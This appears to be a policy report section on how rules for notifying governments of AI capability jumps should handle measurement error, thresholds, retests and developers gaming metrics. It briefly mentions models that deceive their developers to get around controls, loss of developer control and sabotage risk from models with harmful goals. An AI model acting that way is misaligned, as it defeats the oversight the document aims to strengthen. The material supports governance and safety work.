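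A false alarm at the first stage of an AI trigger leads only to one more test, so a low threshold makes sense there. A false notice to a government or the public does much more harm, so a notice should meet the stricter standard of the confirmation stage. If confirmation will take weeks and the possible harm is severe, the evaluator can give the people at risk a provisional warning that states the probability of a false alarm.

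## Writing the standard into notification rules

Specifying error rates and sample sizes in a rule does little good unless the rule also states who must act on an uncertain result and how soon. The main laws on AI incidents focus on harm rather than test scores, so companies' own safety frameworks set much of the policy on measurement error.

### Laws that start from harm

California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act both require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined both laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that most of these duties begin only after harm has occurred. Under SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (its learned parameters) counts as a critical incident only if harm follows. The one exception the paper found is a model that deceives its developer to get around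 controls. Developers would therefore not normally have to report it as an incident under either law if a model suddenly managed to take over a simulated company network in a test.

The laws apply to test results indirectly, through company frameworks. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In the EU, a developer can show compliance by signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. Signatories must give the EU AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management.

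If a company promises in its framework to act when a model "crosses" a threshold but gives no confidence level, outsiders will find it hard to show that it broke the promise. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation under SB 53.

### Safety margins in company frameworks

OpenAI's framework has thresholds called High and Critical, and Google DeepMind's has Critical Capability Levels. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) says both companies and Anthropic have clear internal triggers and firm commitments to hold back a model that lacks the required safeguards.

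Stelling and colleagues are more critical. They scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and the results ranged from 8% to 34%. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could arise unexpectedly. But a margin can't be calculated without a measurable threshold, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. The two assessments differ partly because Mengesha looks at whether triggers exist, while Stelling and colleagues ask whether an outsider could check them.

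Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer between current models and a dangerous capability, equal to a sixfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms). In October 2024, the company disclosed that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this buffer, and it dropped the number. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains in its changelog that the science of evaluation was too immature to predict how large the buffer should be. The 2024 version instead required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, and left the company to judge what counts as far enough.

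A rule can also deal with uncertainty through the timing of its steps. Under the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company would upgrade a model's safeguards while running a follow-up assessment to confirm that the model did not need even stricter ones.

Under Version 3.4, the current one in early December 2026, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. Because the 30 days run from the determination and not from the test result, they never start if the company stays undecided. A notification rule can close this gap by counting from the day the score first meets the stated condition.

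### When a company can't rule a threshold out

Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to set out the main risks from a model with harmful goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for Opus 4.6 anyway, because it had promised one for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. That condition is much easier to judge. Writing a report is a small burden compared with delaying a release, so a lower standard of evidence makes sense for requiring one.

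The threshold has since changed. One way to meet it is now for Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling of the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The doubling is relative to the expected rate and to the fastest rate seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how uncertain it was whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR calculated that the figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated the day before had concluded, with stated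 uncertainty, that Anthropic's newest released model did not meet the threshold.

Version 3.4 gives no confidence level for the doubling, and the choice would matter. If every estimate were as uncertain as METR's for October (about 2, with an interval from 1.3 to 3), three possible rules would work out as follows:

| Rule | Estimate needed | Does 1.97 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Act if 95% confident that the factor is above 2 | 2.8 | No |
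| Act if the best estimate is at least 2 | 2.0 | Barely not |
| Act unless 95% confident that the factor is below 2 | 1.4 | Yes |

Acting on expectations is faster than waiting for benchmark results, which lag behind the research that produced them, so a company that waits may decide too late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them.

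### A real rise still needs an explanation

Even after a rise in capability has passed the measurement checks, its size depends on which earlier model it is measured against. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's model of that name 53 points on a combined index of AI capability. The model scores 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model outside its smaller Flash series, but only 12 above the more recent Gemini 3.8 Flash. If a notification rule doesn't name the predecessor, a developer can nearly halve the reported rise by choosing Gemini 3.8 Flash as the comparison.

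Google DeepMind also found Argon above the trend on its internal index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), the company attributed this to more computation and organisational investment, and reported no significant speed-up in its overall progress.

A rise with this explanation can still be real, and a notice shouldn't wait for the explanation. The cause matters for the next forecast, because a single large investment suggests a one-time step, while AI that speeds up research suggests a steeper trend. Anthropic's threshold also depends on the cause, since it must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computation, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

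Others should also test the developer's explanation. If more computation accounts for Argon's score, the relation between computation and score in Google's earlier models should roughly predict it. "Organisational investment" is harder to test because it has no obvious unit and could explain almost any result after the event.

### An index for surges, with faster triggers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows from banking rules, which can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows unusually fast. The proposal covers models that companies use internally. It estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do as

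effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

where C is effective training compute, A is a score from 0 to 1 for the model's autonomy, and R is a score from 0 to 1 for how many systems and people it can affect. A Capability Surge Index tracks how fast the total for the leading companies is rising. A public coordinator would have to respond to the index with a reasoned public decision on whether to tighten controls.

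Because a trailing index reacts slowly, Mehta adds two faster inputs: how fast scores on standard agent benchmarks are changing, and any result that crosses a threshold declared in advance for a dangerous capability. Crossing such a threshold can trigger tighter controls immediately.

To be cautious, Mehta scores each model at the upper end of its uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, C is 3 × 10²⁶ operations, A is 0.70 with an interval up to 0.85, and R is 0.15 with an interval up to 0.25. Multiplying the best estimates gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, below an illustrative limit of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest tier. The upper ends give 6.4 × 10²⁵, which puts the model in that tier. The interval for A is wide because the company disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the company could benefit from disclosing more and narrowing it. Using both upper ends is stricter than it looks, though, because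 both factors are unlikely to be that high at once if their errors are independent.

The index rises when companies connect the same model to more systems, so a rise doesn't always indicate a capability jump. It can also miss an industry-wide rise in autonomy, because A is relative to the most autonomous system so far. If every company's agents become more autonomous by the same proportion, A doesn't change, and the faster inputs would have to detect the rise. Mehta presents the thresholds as illustrations to calibrate in a pilot, and nobody has yet tested the system.

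### Eight criteria and the problem of gradual harm

Gomez and colleagues designed a sequence of eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. The sequence asks:

1. whether AI contributed to the incident;
2. whether the incident falls within the framework's scope;
3. whether it belongs on a short list for immediate escalation, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, stolen weights or loss of the developer's control;
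4. whether it shares a root cause with earlier incidents;
5. what kind of harm it did and how severe the harm was;
6. whether containing it requires several countries;
7. whether irreversible damage in one country affects others;
8. whether it was a near miss that revealed a wider weakness.

The team applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two led to a lower-level alert, and three were discarded. The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign, but gradual harm was harder to assess. OpenAI had reported that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. No single conversation would have met the severity threshold, and the case was escalated only because the fourth criterion let assessors group the conversations. Even then, the harm did not reach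 the required level in any single category on the quantified scale, so the result depended on judgement.

Another problem is that a continuing harm triggers the rule either permanently or never. Gomez and colleagues propose reacting to an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. This resembles comparing a score with its expected gain, but a significance test is of little use at this scale because, by the simple formula for chance error, a change of about 2,000 people from one week to another would be statistically significant. Companies first have to agree on what to count, and the rule then has to specify how large an increase is unacceptable.

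The ten cases provide some evidence about misses but almost none about false alarms, because the team chose known incidents rather than a sample of ordinary events. The framework covers events rather than test scores, but its finding on gradual harm applies equally to small surpluses that add up over several models.

### Notifying before confirmation

Public health has a precedent for early notices. The International Health Regulations require countries to notify the World Health Organization of events that may become international emergencies, without waiting for certainty. Mengesha describes this as mandatory escalation with a time limit, which gives everyone the same information while the facts are still unclear. Gomez and colleagues note that for a few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, countries must report even a single case.

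Unlike a case of smallpox, which is a distinct finding, a rise of a few points on a benchmark may be chance. A list of findings that always require notice therefore suits results that are very unlikely to come from luck, such as the first complete takeover of a realistic network. For ordinary score rises, it makes more sense to send a provisional notice and then confirm or withdraw it after another test.

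*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) supports a low bar for the first stage. Its proposal for a hypothetical government AI project sets the threshold for reporting a capability well below the one at which the project must pause.

### A staged notice, worked through

Suppose a rule sets the expected gain for a developer's next model at 4 points and requires a provisional notice if the rise exceeds this by more than 1.645 standard errors, the 5% level. The old model scores 48% on 300 tasks and the new one scores 60%, so the rise exceeds the expected gain by 8 points. By Wang's rule for paired comparisons, the standard error is 2.9 points, so the excess is 2.8 standard errors and the developer sends the notice. If the expected gain itself had a standard error of 2 points, the excess would be 2.3 standard errors, which would still require a notice.

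The notice should not present this as a confirmed jump. An observed excess of 8 points is about 46 times as likely when the true excess is 8 points as when the model is exactly on trend. If 1% of such comparisons are real jumps, the probability that this is one is about 32%. If 5% are, the probability is about 71%.

An outside team then gives both models 400 fresh tasks under the same conditions. To confirm a jump at the 1% level, the excess must be at least 2.33 standard errors, or 5.8 points. The gain is 7 points, so the excess is 3 points, or 1.2 standard errors. A true excess of 8 points would have passed about 81% of the time, so the failure to confirm is evidence against an excess that large. The upper 95% limit for the excess is 7.1 points. The team therefore downgrades the general alarm.

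But the rule also named certain dangerous skills before testing, and 40 of the 400 fresh tasks test one of them. The old model solved 2 of those 40 tasks, and the new one solved 14.

| | First test | All fresh tasks | Dangerous subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 300 | 400 | 40 of the 400 |
| Gain | 12 points | 7 points | 30 points |
| Expected gain | 4 points | 4 points | 4 points |
| Excess | 8 points | 3 points | 26 points |
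| Excess in standard errors | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.0 to 3.6 |
| Decision | Provisional notice | Downgrade | Separate alert stays open |

The 7-point gain on all 400 tasks is a net gain of 28 tasks, 12 of them in the subset. On the other 360 tasks, the gain is 16 tasks, or 4.4 points, almost exactly as expected. Nearly all of the remaining excess comes from the dangerous skill, a pattern not visible in the average.

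The range of 3.0 to 3.6 depends on which tasks each model solved. If the new model solved both of the old model's tasks and 12 more, an exact paired test gives a 1 in 4,096 chance of a result this one-sided if there was no improvement. If it failed those two and solved 14 others, the chance is about 1 in 480. With ten named subsets and a 1% limit on the chance of any false alarm, each subset needs a probability below 1 in 1,000, so only the first case would pass. The testers must therefore report the result for every task.

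This is still the first evidence about the subset, and it comes from only 40 tasks, so the alert stays provisional until the team has tested the skill on new ones. About 140 new tasks would give an 80% chance of detecting a true excess of 15 points at the 1% significance level. In the meantime, the notice can go to the organisations that defend against this particular skill instead of to everyone who received the first notice.

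### What the notice must contain

| Item | Entry in the first notice of the example |
|---|---|
| Status | Provisional, with the date of the next decision |
| Models | Exact versions of the new model and the named predecessor |
| Result | 48% to 60% on 300 tasks, with the metric and test conditions for both models |
| Expected gain | 4 points, with the baseline and the date on which the developer registered it |
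| Excess | 8 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 13.7 |
| Chance of a false alarm | 29% to 68%, depending on how common real jumps are |
| Dangerous skills | Results for every registered subset, including those that did not change |
| Checks | Which explanations the developer has ruled out, and which remain open |
| Interim action | What recipients should do before the retest, and what they need not do yet |
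| Withheld details | What the developer left out, and why |

Some details, such as a working method of attack, should go only to those who need them. Anthropic's policy is a partial model for this, since the company must disclose that it has redacted something and aims to give a brief reason.

An urgent notice also needs a fast route. Hastings-Woodhouse describes a US government system that, in its first year, cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, so in many places a rule would first have to specify who receives the notice. Mengesha proposes that companies, infrastructure operators and public agencies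 file their planned responses in advance, so that a hospital, for example, would already know what to do when it received a provisional notice.

### Who retests and what withdraws a notice

Because the developer has an interest in the result, a public institute or an independent evaluator that the regulator chooses should run the retest. The developer would have to supply both models, the old test environment and enough computing time. Anthropic's criteria for reviewers of its risk reports are a useful starting point: relevant expertise, no financial interest in the company, and a livelihood that doesn't depend entirely on companies like it. Anthropic gives those reviewers 30 days to comment.

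If the retest misses its deadline, the notice should stay in force. Otherwise a developer could end it by being slow to provide access.

The team can withdraw a notice if the evaluator finds a specific fault, such as a broken grader, and shows that the excess disappears after the repair. It can also withdraw the notice if results on the fresh tasks rule out an excess of the size stated in the rule. In both cases, no registered subset can still have an open alert. In the example, the upper limit of 7.1 points rules out an excess of 8 points, but the alert on the dangerous skill is still open, so the team downgrades the notice instead of withdrawing it.

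A non-significant retest on a small set of tasks is not enough reason to withdraw a notice, and neither is finding that the gain came from something like extra computation. A withdrawal should go to everyone who received the original notice, with an explanation of what went wrong. A public count of confirmed and withdrawn notices would also help recipients judge how much to trust the next one.

### Deterring a flattering choice of metric

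Registering the metric, predecessor and tasks before training ends removes most of a developer's freedom to make a rise look ordinary. However, when Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance in 2024, it argued that predefined tests can miss new risks and that its most accurate tests changed often. A rule can allow for this by letting developers add tests while barring them from dropping registered ones before the next review. A new test could then trigger a notice, after a correction for the number of tests, but could not cancel one.

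Mehta adapts three remedies from banking, where banks have lowered their required capital by choosing favourable assumptions. Regulators would publish standard scoring tables, developers would disclose the standard result next to their own, and outside auditors could check both, with penalties for material misreporting. Banking rules also set a floor, so a bank's own risk figure can't count for less than 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard metric in the example showed an excess of 8 points and the developer's preferred metric showed 2, the excess would count as 5.8 points under the same floor. That would still trigger the provisional notice, which requires only 4.7. The 72.5% figure has no special justification for AI, so a regulator would have to choose its own.

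Developers can also avoid a notice by timing their releases. Suppose the developer in the example splits its 12-point improvement into two releases of 6 points each. If the rule expects 4 points per release, each excess is only 2 points and neither sets off a notice. Comparing the second release with the original model still gives an excess of only 4 points, because the developer has claimed the expected gain twice. Setting the expected gain per month instead of per release prevents this. The rule should also keep a running total of the excesses, and it should cover models in internal use so that a developer can't avoid a notice by postponing the public release.

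Penalties have to be large enough to matter, and a $1 million fine may be small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model. Mengesha suggests that companies post a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when a trigger they have declared is met. Under a notification rule, a developer should also lose the bond if an audit finds that it ran a registered test and left out the result.
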